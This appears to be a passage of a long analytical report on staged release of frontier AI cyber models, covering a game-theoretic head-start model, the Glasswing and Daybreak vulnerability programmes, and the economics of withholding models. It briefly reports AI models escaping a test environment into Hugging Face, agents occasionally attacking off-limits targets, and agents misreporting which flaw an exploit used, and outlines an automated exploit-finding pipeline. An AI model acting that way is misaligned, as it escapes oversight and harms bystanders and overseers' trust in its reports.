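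In the full game, attack frequency rises from 0.27 when both sides have GPT-4o to 0.34 when both have Mythos Preview, and the defender is hardly better off. Limiting the attacker to Opus 4.6 lowers the frequency to 0.26. To test how much the results depended on the exact rates, Landolt and colleagues solved the game again with 150 random draws of the rates for each of four model upgrades. Early access for defenders was the best choice in 80 to 95% of draws, depending on the upgrade. The share was highest for the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which had a median window of 12 rounds, or 84 days.

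The 12-round window is for a single flaw. With two flaws, the best window is 24 rounds, or 168 days, because the defender can take only one step per round. Compared with immediate release, that window improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units, while the developer loses 1.2 units from the delay, for a net gain of 2.28.

By this measure, the 13-day previews of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon were far too short, at less than two rounds each. Anthropic waited 63 days, or nine rounds, between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public. That is at the low end of the model's range for one flaw, 9 to 15 rounds in the middle 80% of draws. But the public version of Fable has filters on its cyber abilities, so for hacking, defenders have in effect kept their head start.

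### How far to trust the model

The success rates in the table are estimates, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues got them by having the language model GPT-5.1 play five different security specialists. Each specialist read test results and system cards, then estimated how often a given model would complete each step. The random draws reflect how much the five estimates differed. Because the same model produced all five, they could well share a mistake that the draws would not show, so the 80 to 95% is weak evidence that the rates are right.

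The recommended length of the window also depends heavily on c. The researchers had no public data on what a delay costs, so they chose a value from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the whole game. If c is high enough, the developer does best by releasing immediately. The researchers accept that the model supports a strategy but not a precise number of days.

The game's assumptions nearly guarantee that early access helps defenders, because an attacker with worse tools can hardly do more damage if nothing else changes. The useful result is the size of the benefit, which at the estimated rates is large compared with a modest loss from delay.

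The game leaves out other things that change during a real window. It has no leaks, so the attacker never gets the new model early. It also has no rival developers, whereas OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol only 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI reports that Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack in 7 of 10 attempts. If attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere, the delay still hurts the developer but no longer helps defenders.

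Some of the simplifications favour the defender, who can see exactly how far the attacker has got. Others exaggerate the harm, since the attacker ignores cost. The game also covers at most three flaws. The best window doubled when the number of flaws rose from one to two, and a real maintainer may have hundreds.

In the model, defenders' welfare depended most on how quickly they could write and test patches. If nearly half of all machines installed a patch each week, instead of a ninth, attackers would gain almost nothing from diffing. Faster updates could therefore provide some of the benefit of a longer window without keeping the agent from anyone.

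### Project Glasswing: 271 flaws fixed, thousands waiting

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, choosing participants whose software many others depend on. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). In all, more than 40 organisations were to get access.

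By 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

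Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has the clearest result. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla should be among the organisations most likely to benefit from a head start, because it owns the code, employs people who know it well and can send updates straight to users.

The results for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, were much more mixed. Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. Maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported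 to them, some of which were unchecked because the maintainers had asked for reports straight away.

That is about 14% of the serious flaws reported. Anthropic pointed out that most of the usual 90 days remained and that some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. It also admitted adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". Some maintainers had asked it to slow down to give them time to design patches.

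Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That real-world figure looks encouraging next to the Oracle's Gambit model, in which writing, testing and shipping a patch with Mythos Preview takes about seven weeks. But this early average may mostly include easy cases, because slow patches aren't counted until they are finished.

Companies using a weaker, publicly available model patched flaws faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's own code, companies used it with Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic didn't say how serious those flaws were, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. It attributed the speed mainly to companies being able to change their own code without going through a volunteer.

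Both developers have since put more effort into fixing flaws. In its plans for expanding Glasswing, Anthropic promised to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and distributing the patches. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) stated that "discovery alone does not protect users" and announced a scheme in which security engineers check an agent's findings and help maintainers write patches.

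### GPT-6 Cyber and OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of access for approved users, based on the type of work. Daybreak Blue gives them OpenAI's general models without the outer filters on cyber requests, for tasks such as reviewing code, studying malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security, which will also write exploits and test other people's systems with permission.

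OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The figures show how often each model carried them out:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

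Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because GPT-5.6 Sol's own training still led it to refuse.

GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, followed on 5 November. It is the first of OpenAI's Cyber models to be rated "Critical", the company's top risk level for hacking. According to NDTV, a few customers got it first, and the rest of Daybreak Red was to get it over the following weeks and had GPT-5.6 Cyber until then. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The wider group of defenders therefore had a strong model while they waited, though it was one generation behind.

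Before the launch, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, even though several generations of AI models, including Mythos Preview, had already examined the browser. They also used it to show that 30 known problems were worse than Mozilla had thought, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. So even if defenders use a head start to patch every known flaw in a program, it may be protected only until the next model arrives.

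OpenAI's largest test was on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that also runs Android phones and much of the world's cloud computing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how it worked:

1. A first group of agents picked out the 7% of the code that an ordinary user could reach and that mattered for security.
2. A second group searched that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
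3. Other agents tried to trigger each one on an isolated machine, and succeeded with 1,724.
4. A further group wrote exploits for the most promising flaws. After removing duplicates, OpenAI counted 948 separate flaws that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.
5. The system wrote a patch for each of the 948, and people reviewed the exploits and patches before sending anything to the maintainers.

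The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,280 per exploitable flaw. Human review was necessary because, in an early run, 20 of the 200 successful exploits the agents claimed had used a different flaw from the one they were meant to test.

With the same setup, GPT-5.6 Sol produced exploits for 166 flaws, according to Clubic. This is better evidence that one generation can make a large difference than the panel's estimates are, but it comes from a single target and from the company selling the newer model.

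After ten days, the Linux kernel's main code contained patches for 61 of the 948 flaws. Another 43 had patches waiting, and people were reporting or publicly discussing 299. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying a report by the security news site CyberScoop, said that all the flaws in Firefox, Linux and the compression tool Brotli had been patched. That can't be right for Linux, because OpenAI had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was still working through the rest.

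| Search | Flaws found | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, open-source projects | 530 serious flaws reported by 22 May | 75 |
| GPT-6 Cyber, Firefox | 81 of high severity | "Many", with no exact number |
| GPT-6 Cyber, Linux kernel | 948 exploitable | 61 after ten days |

OpenAI may deserve little credit even for the 61 Linux patches. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* treats them as a sign that some of the flaws weren't new. NDTV reports that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown, which leaves 360 that somebody already knew about. OpenAI's discovery of those 360, more than a third of the list, gave defenders no head start over everyone else. This fits Landolt and colleagues' view that separate searchers increasingly find the same flaws.

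### Who comes first, and who waits

Under either scheme, a private company decides whose software gets protected first. Some of Glasswing's first partners were also Anthropic's investors, suppliers or competitors. Partners had to keep their findings confidential until Anthropic relaxed the rules the following month, as ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported. The developer also chooses the length of the window based on its own costs. Landolt and colleagues note that this may make the window shorter than would be best for society.

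Someone has to choose which defenders get the stronger agent first, because giving it to everyone at once would be a general release. Software used by billions of people is a reasonable place to start, because one patch to it protects many users. But that reasoning doesn't require the developer to choose alone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block those that present unacceptable risks. His proposal would limit a developer's freedom to release a dangerous model, but it doesn't settle which defenders should get that model first. The neutral board for staged releases that researchers proposed in 2021 comes closer to addressing that question.

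Small organisations and most countries outside the United States have to wait. The named Glasswing launch partners were all based in the United States. In August, OpenAI's early partners for GPT-5.6-Cyber included Accenture, Cisco, CrowdStrike, IBM and PwC, according to The Hacker News (2026). A bank in Nairobi without access still benefits from some of this work, because it gets the same Firefox patches as everyone else, but probably nobody in these programmes has checked the payment software the bank wrote for itself. If the bank is also slow to install updates, it could be worse off for a while, because each new patch gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes.

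OpenAI has presented its approach as fairer. When it launched GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, a week after Mythos Preview, it offered broader access for verified defenders rather than for a small group of major companies, according to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity*. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals now take part in Daybreak, but participants still face restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were still running into frequent refusals from leading models. Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

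That complaint is only partly right. A Blue user can still find flaws, write patches and test them, which covers nearly all the defender's steps in the Landolt model. But the user mostly can't write advanced exploits to learn which flaws are urgent. This may not matter much to someone with ten suspected flaws, because they can fix all ten. But OpenAI, with 1,724 confirmed flaws in Linux, relied on exploits to decide which ones the maintainers should see first.

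### Access can leak

Wider access reduces the unfairness but makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation independently has a 1% chance of letting an attacker into its account during the window. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 1,000, at least one is almost certain.

A stolen account is less serious than stolen weights because the developer can monitor the account and shut it off, whereas a thief with the weights could keep the model permanently. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. By default, customers using Daybreak Red through the API can connect only from approved internet addresses, according to IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd*. These measures make a stolen password harder to use, but they don't stop a dishonest employee at an approved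 company.

Days before it announced Glasswing, Anthropic accidentally exposed 512,000 lines of its own source code, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing* (2026). The exposed code was ordinary software, not the weights of Mythos Preview, but the leak gives some reason to doubt that a company can keep every secret for 84 days.

The agent may also do harm without being stolen. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI later built a test in which an agent must attack one service and leave easy targets nearby untouched. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left them untouched in 99.93% of trials, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. With the instructions, it did so every time. Clubic noted that OpenAI declined to tell reporters what happened in the other 0.07%. If thousands of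 defenders use an agent all day, such rare cases could come up fairly often.

### Danger as advertising

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers that the model is very good. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) made this complaint about Glasswing, calling it "a fantastic PR move" and rejecting the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. TechRadar reacted similarly to OpenAI's Linux report, which came out the day before GPT-6 Cyber and promoted an unnamed "upcoming" model. It said the report "reads like guerilla marketing" but thought the results were too important to ignore.

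Others took the danger more seriously. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction on the day it was announced. Simon Willison is an independent software developer, so he had no obvious reason to help Anthropic sell anything, but he was judging before most of the evidence existed.

The commercial motive exists, but it doesn't make the claims false. The best outside support for them comes from Mozilla, which can check reported flaws against its own code. Its security bulletin of 27 October credits OpenAI's researchers with finding several of the flaws fixed in Firefox 159, according to Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos*. This confirms that the agents find real and serious flaws. It doesn't settle Schneier's point about whether Mythos Preview was better than its rivals.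 Settling that would require giving several models the same code and budget.

Secrecy about the remaining flaws is harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers, but withholding them could also hide an exaggerated claim. It has promised to publish much more once patches are in wide use. Until then, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for most of the 10,000 flaws, and slower patching will prolong the wait.

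## The business case: prices, revenue and investors

Developers also stage releases to make money. An AI company has to pay for its chips even while it is still testing its newest model, and selling a weaker agent brings in revenue in the meantime. The weaker agent usually needs less computation per customer, and it attracts people who may later pay for a stronger one. Economists studied the same choices for printers, books and computers long before AI agents existed. Their best-known result on launch order favours selling the stronger product first, but AI developers often do the opposite.

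### Why a seller makes a worse product

In 1990 IBM released a cheaper version of one of its laser printers that worked at half the speed. An American computer magazine found that the two printers were identical except for a few extra chips IBM had added to the cheaper one to slow it down (University of Groningen, *Damaged goods*, 2017). Deneckere and McAfee's *Damaged Goods* (1996) explained this practice as price discrimination, which means getting customers who value a product more to pay more for it.

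This example uses invented numbers and assumes no running costs. Ten firms each value a strong agent at 100 and a weak one at 40. Ninety ordinary users each value the strong agent at 30 and the weak one at 25. The seller can't tell firms from ordinary users, so it has to offer everyone the same choice.

| Offer | Who buys | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent only, at 100 | 10 firms | 1,000 |
| Strong agent only, at 30 | Everyone | 3,000 |
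| Weak agent at 25, strong agent at 85 | 90 users buy the weak one, 10 firms the strong one | 2,250 + 850 = 3,100 |

With both agents on sale, the seller can't charge the firms 100 for the strong agent, because they could buy the weak one instead. At a price of 25, the weak agent would leave each firm with a benefit of 40 − 25 = 15. A firm will choose the strong agent only if that leaves it at least as well off, so the most it will pay is 100 − 15 = 85.

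The seller earns 100 more than it would by selling the strong agent to everyone at 30, but each firm pays 55 more and the users get a worse agent. Customers can also benefit from a weak agent. With 40 firms and 60 users, a seller that had only the strong agent would charge 100 and sell only to the firms, because 40 × 100 is more than 100 × 30. Adding a weak agent at 25 would raise its revenue from 4,000 to 4,900, cut the firms' price to 85 and give the users an agent they would otherwise go without. Deneckere and McAfee had this case in mind when they wrote that damaging a product may benefit everyone.

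McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, worked out exactly when the practice pays. Let v be what a customer would pay for the full product, λ(v) what the same customer would pay for the reduced one, and c the cost of supplying either. A reduced version raises profit if the ratio

(λ(v) − c) / (v − c)

falls as v rises, at around the price the seller would charge for the full product alone. In the example c is zero, and the ratio falls from 25/30, or 83%, for the users to 40% for the firms. If the firms also valued the weak agent at 83% of the strong one, they would accept a price of only 42 for the strong one, and revenue from the two versions would be about 2,670. The seller would do better to sell the strong agent to everyone.

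In McAfee's analysis, the best reduced version of a product keeps what ordinary customers want and removes what the highest-paying ones want. The cyber filters on Claude Fable come close to this, since they matter little to a lawyer and a great deal to a security company. If Anthropic were using the filters for price discrimination, it should charge more for the less restricted Claude Mythos. But AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic may still profit from keeping Mythos scarce, for instance if companies that get it then move other work to Claude.

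Claude Sonnet 5 costs a fifth as much as either of the two larger models. That gap could come from price discrimination, lower running costs or both.

This kind of price discrimination also requires the seller to have some market power, because nobody will buy a reduced product if a rival sells the full one at the same price. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic cut Claude Opus prices by 20% in September 2026, after a fivefold cut by OpenAI in July, and that the Chinese company Moonshot charged half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 for its Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer in this market can hold back its best agent, but the agent it sells has to be about as good as others at the same price.

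A limited supply of chips gives developers another reason to sell a weaker agent, even without price discrimination. Suppose the weak agent in the example needs a fifth of the computing power, roughly the cost difference between GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding test. The chips needed to serve ten firms with the strong agent and 90 users with the weak one could serve only 28 customers if everyone got the strong one. A seller with that many chips and only the strong agent would earn at most 1,000 instead of 3,100. Anthropic faces this kind of shortage. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company's prospectus, the document it published for investors before its shares went on sale, warns that it must compete for computing power with much larger companies and may fail to divide its supply well between training and customers.

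### Which version should come first

So far the seller has offered both versions at once. In *Market Segmentation, Cannibalization, and the Timing of Product Introductions*, Moorthy and Png (1992) asked when a seller would do better to launch two products one after the other. Their seller has both products ready and can promise future prices and qualities. Its problem is cannibalisation, when a cheap product takes sales from an expensive one. In the example, cannibalisation forces the seller to cut the price of the strong agent from 100 to 85.

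Delaying the weak agent makes it a less attractive substitute. Suppose it comes out a year after the strong one, and the firms value a benefit next year half as much as one today. Waiting for the weak agent is then worth 7.5 to each firm instead of 15, so the seller can charge 92.5 for the strong agent now. The seller gains 75 from the firms but has to wait a year for 2,250 from the users. That is worthwhile only if the wait costs it less than about 3% of the 2,250. Moorthy and Png found that launching in sequence beats launching together when cannibalisation is a problem and customers are more impatient than the seller. A seller that cannot make binding promises has much less to gain from launching in sequence.

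Bhattacharya, Krishnan and Mahajan (2003) show in *Operationalizing technology improvements in product development decision-making* that, in their model, a company launching a strong and a weak product at different times should launch the strong one first. Publishers do the same when they release a hardback before the paperback.

Intel, however, launched its slower processors before its faster ones around 2000, and computer makers followed the same order. Bhattacharya and colleagues explained this by dropping the assumption that both products are ready. In their model, the weak product can go on sale in the first period, but the technology for the strong one isn't finished until the second. Holding back the weak product still protects later sales of the strong one, but now the seller earns nothing in the meantime. They found that releasing the weak product first is often better under these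 conditions, and even more so when the seller faces a competitor.

Offering upgrades makes releasing the weak agent first profitable in more cases. In the example, the seller could sell the weak agent to all 100 customers now at 25 and later offer the firms an upgrade at 60 (100 minus 40). Total revenue would be 2,500 + 600 = 3,100, the same as from launching both agents together, but the seller would receive 2,500 of it before finishing the strong agent.

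An AI agent fits this second model better than the first. A safety test that a model hasn't yet passed delays its release just as unfinished technology would. Customers also pay by the month or by the token, so someone who uses the weaker agent in May can still switch to the stronger one in June. Moorthy and Png, by contrast, were writing about durable products, where a sale today can remove a customer from the market for years.

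A later paper, *Increasing Quality Sequence*, found a reason to release a weaker product first even when the technology isn't improving. If the most demanding customers already own a substitute, the seller may do best to serve everyone else first and release the better product when those customers are ready to replace theirs. This could also describe part of the AI market, since many large companies already use a rival's agent.

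Early customers can also bring in later ones. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude at home press their employers to buy it. PitchBook's analyst note on the prospectus estimated that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, whereas the cost of switching suppliers lasts. If that is right, a company that builds Claude into its software this year may well stay with it when a competitor briefly has a better model. Developers also learn from what early customers try to do, though OpenAI and Anthropic could learn much the same from any release, weak or strong.

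### Whether early sales pay for later models

Anthropic's revenue growth in spring 2026 is the best available test of the funding argument, because the company was withholding its strongest model at the time. On 6 April, the day before it announced Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic put its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at over $30 billion. Particle News reported that the run rate had reached about $47 billion by early May, which is a little under $4 billion a month.

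The actual revenue later disclosed in the prospectus agrees fairly well with that run rate. L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reported $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier. Subtracting second-quarter revenue leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Access to Anthropic's strongest models |
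|---|---|---|---|
| First | About $4.7 billion | Not calculated | Before Mythos Preview was announced |
| Second | $11.56 billion | About 145% | Mythos Preview restricted; Fable 5 on sale for a few days in June, then withdrawn |
| Third | $16.96 billion | About 47% | Fable 5 restored, Fable 5.1 from September; Mythos restricted |

According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, in the newsletter itbb, the US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5 went on sale in June. Nearly all of the second quarter's revenue must therefore have come from Opus 4.7 and other weaker models, which were evidently good enough to sell in huge amounts.

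It is less clear whether those sales pay for the next model. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity and earned $4.6 billion, so investors covered the difference. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Both are small compared with revenue, which suggests that sales had begun to roughly cover its spending, including research. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had used little of its investors' money. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

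Future models will cost much more. By 30 September Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Early sales can't cover this unless they keep growing quickly. They probably contribute more to later models by attracting investment than by paying for them directly.

Investors raised their valuation of Anthropic from $183 billion in December 2025 to $965 billion on 1 June 2026, after a $65 billion funding round (Fortune, 2026). On 10 April, the valuation was around $380 billion, presumably from a round that took place before the Mythos announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted that the company had passed OpenAI to become the most valuable AI start-up while Mythos was not yet widely available.

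Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, with its shares priced at $83. They closed 17% higher on a day when the wider market fell by more than 2%. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion at the close. The sale raised $81.3 billion, of which Anthropic was to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That is nearly five times its third-quarter revenue.

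OpenAI was also raising money soon after it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's listing. According to Bloomberg, it was then arranging a funding round at a $1.25 trillion valuation and had put off its own listing until 2027. OpenAI doesn't have to publish accounts until it lists, so outsiders can't check its run rate against quarterly revenue as they can for Anthropic.

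### What Anthropic told investors about holding models back

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October as part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies must file before they first sell shares to the public. About 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages describe risks, compared with 38 pages for the rocket company SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Several of the risks Anthropic lists concern the release of models.

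Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't adopt similar limits. It also warned that its success depends on continuing to develop the most advanced models. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of one quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. A long gap between releases could therefore hurt sales, but the figure doesn't show by how much. It reflects how quickly customers switch to a new Claude model, and some of them would have kept paying for the old one if no new one had come out.

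Another risk is that Anthropic misjudges a model. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company regularly has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but can't guarantee that it will recognise every capability it should restrict. If it discovers such a capability after release, it might have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". Staged release reduces this cost if the problem appears while only a few customers depend on the model.

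Governments can also interrupt sales. According to the prospectus, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The government later lifted the restrictions, but the company warned that something similar could happen again.

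These costs are harder to bear because customers pay for what they use, while many of Anthropic's computing costs are fixed. If a delay slowed growth for long enough, the company could run short of cash or default on its financing agreements. But outside shareholders have little power to force a release. A single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. Axios suggested in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that this might lead some investors to value the shares less.

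Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of its work and its willingness to pay for safety. As he read it, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would slow its development only if the rest of the industry did the same. Five weeks later, the company went somewhat further. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models and put off the early training of its next one by six weeks, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News.

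### Measuring how share prices react

A model release might raise a developer's share price because investors expect more sales, and a delay might lower it. Researchers usually measure such effects with an event study. Chaney, Devinney and Winer (1989), in *The Impact of New Product Introductions on the Market Value of Firms*, applied the method to new products. It compares the share's actual return on the day of an announcement with the return it would probably have had anyway:

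abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

The researcher estimates a and b from the share's behaviour over an earlier period. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.5, so the share usually moves one and a half times as far as the market. If the market falls by 2% on the day of a release, the share should fall by about 3%. If the share falls by only 1%, the abnormal return is plus 2%.

One release isn't enough to show an effect of that size. If a share's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 4%, the reaction to a single release has to exceed about 8% to stand out clearly from chance. An average reaction of about 2% across 16 releases would be enough. Both figures assume that no other important news coincides with the releases, which is rarely safe to assume in AI.

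Anthropic had no public share price when it announced Mythos Preview or released Fable 5, so the method can't measure how those launches affected its value. By 30 November, its shares hadn't traded long enough to estimate a and b reliably, which makes their rise after that day's delay hard to interpret. Google and Microsoft have long trading records, but they sell so many other things that even an important model might barely move their shares.

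Staged release also complicates event studies, which detect only reactions to unexpected news, because investors learn about a model in steps. If they learn nearly everything from a preview in April, the share price may not move at the public launch in June, even if the model will earn billions. A study of staged releases would therefore have to measure the reaction to the first credible news of a model separately from the reactions to the preview, the announcement of the model's price and the general release.

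### Whether caution is a way to raise money

Some critics suspect that developers hold back models and publish warnings to impress investors. Three days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Nolan (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that withholding the model was unusual for a company reportedly preparing to go public, but could pay off in the long run. Limiting access may also help a company's reputation because few people can find the model's faults.

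*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, also raised points about timing and sincerity. It noted that Anthropic filed its confidential draft prospectus on 1 June and, on 4 June, published *When AI builds itself*, a report warning that AI was speeding up its own development. The report proposed a slowdown only if rivals verifiably slowed down too. The article also noted that an unauthorised group got into Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day it was announced.

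Bhattacharya and colleagues' model gives the critics some indirect support. In it, a seller planning to offer upgrades does better not to announce the stronger product in advance, because the announcement encourages customers to wait. Anthropic publicised Mythos Preview while it was selling Opus 4.7. The harm to sales among monthly customers was probably small, but it is difficult to see what Anthropic gained by advertising a model to them that they couldn't buy. Investors were a likelier audience, but so were the maintainers and governments that Anthropic said it wanted to warn, so this argument doesn't establish that the critics are right.

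The coincidences in timing are weak evidence because large AI companies are nearly always raising money or announcing something. Suppose a company has four well-separated funding events in 240 days and makes eight announcements on days chosen at random. Each announcement has a 25% chance of falling within a week of a funding event, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75^8, or about 90%. A critic would need to show that warnings cluster around funding events more than a company's other announcements do.

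*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* accepts that Anthropic published its June report knowing about the filing, but rejects the charge of hypocrisy because the company had recently lost business over one of its safety positions. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This shows that Anthropic will give up some revenue for a principle, but not that it did so by restricting Mythos, which was a separate decision.

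The State of AI argues that Anthropic's earlier talk of existential risk helped its brand and had little downside, whereas a company is legally liable for what its prospectus tells investors. But companies mostly face that liability for leaving risks out. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies stock-market listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The 93 pages are therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic isn't hiding its concerns, but they reveal little about how probable it thinks each danger is.

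The revenue a developer gave up by restricting access would be better evidence of its motive. If Anthropic had too few chips to serve Mythos Preview to everyone in April, it gave up little by limiting access, and caution and scarcity would have led to the same decision. It gave up much more if it had spare chips and customers ready to pay. Internal records of capacity and demand could show which was true. Release criteria written before the company tested the model would also help, because a developer that follows such criteria can't easily time a launch to suit investors.

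Two decisions are difficult to explain if restraint is only a sales technique. Anthropic announced its November delay 11 days after its listing, when it had already sold its shares, and OpenAI's reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra made the model look worse. Neither case proves that caution was the only motive, since a listed company still cares about its share price and Anthropic will need more capital to meet its commitments.

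Revenue figures can't establish whether withholding a model increases sales. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145% in the quarter when it withheld its strongest model and by about 47% in the next, when a public version was on sale for much of the time. Mowshowitz suggests other explanations for the slowdown, including customers' dislike of several Opus models, Fable's data retention rules, strong competition from GPT-6 Astra and a seasonal dip in use. Percentage growth also tends to fall as a company gets larger. The difference between the quarters is much smaller in dollars, with revenue rising by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

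There is no estimate of what Anthropic would have earned if it had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April. The suspension of Fable 5 in June offers a rare chance to make a partial estimate, because the government, not Anthropic, chose the date. Anthropic could use its daily billing records to compare customers who had started using Fable 5 with similar customers who had never used it. If the first group spent less when the model was suspended and more when it returned, relative to the second group, the difference would be a fair estimate of what access to the stronger model is worth in sales. Quarterly revenue is too coarse for this comparison.

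## The objection that the public sees only the weaker agents

A developer can use a stronger agent internally while it sells a weaker one. The stronger agent is probably most valuable for AI research, because it can help build an even better successor. Critics of staged release object that a developer can use its best agents to extend its lead and take serious risks, while everyone else judges it by the weaker agent it sells.

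### What the critics fear

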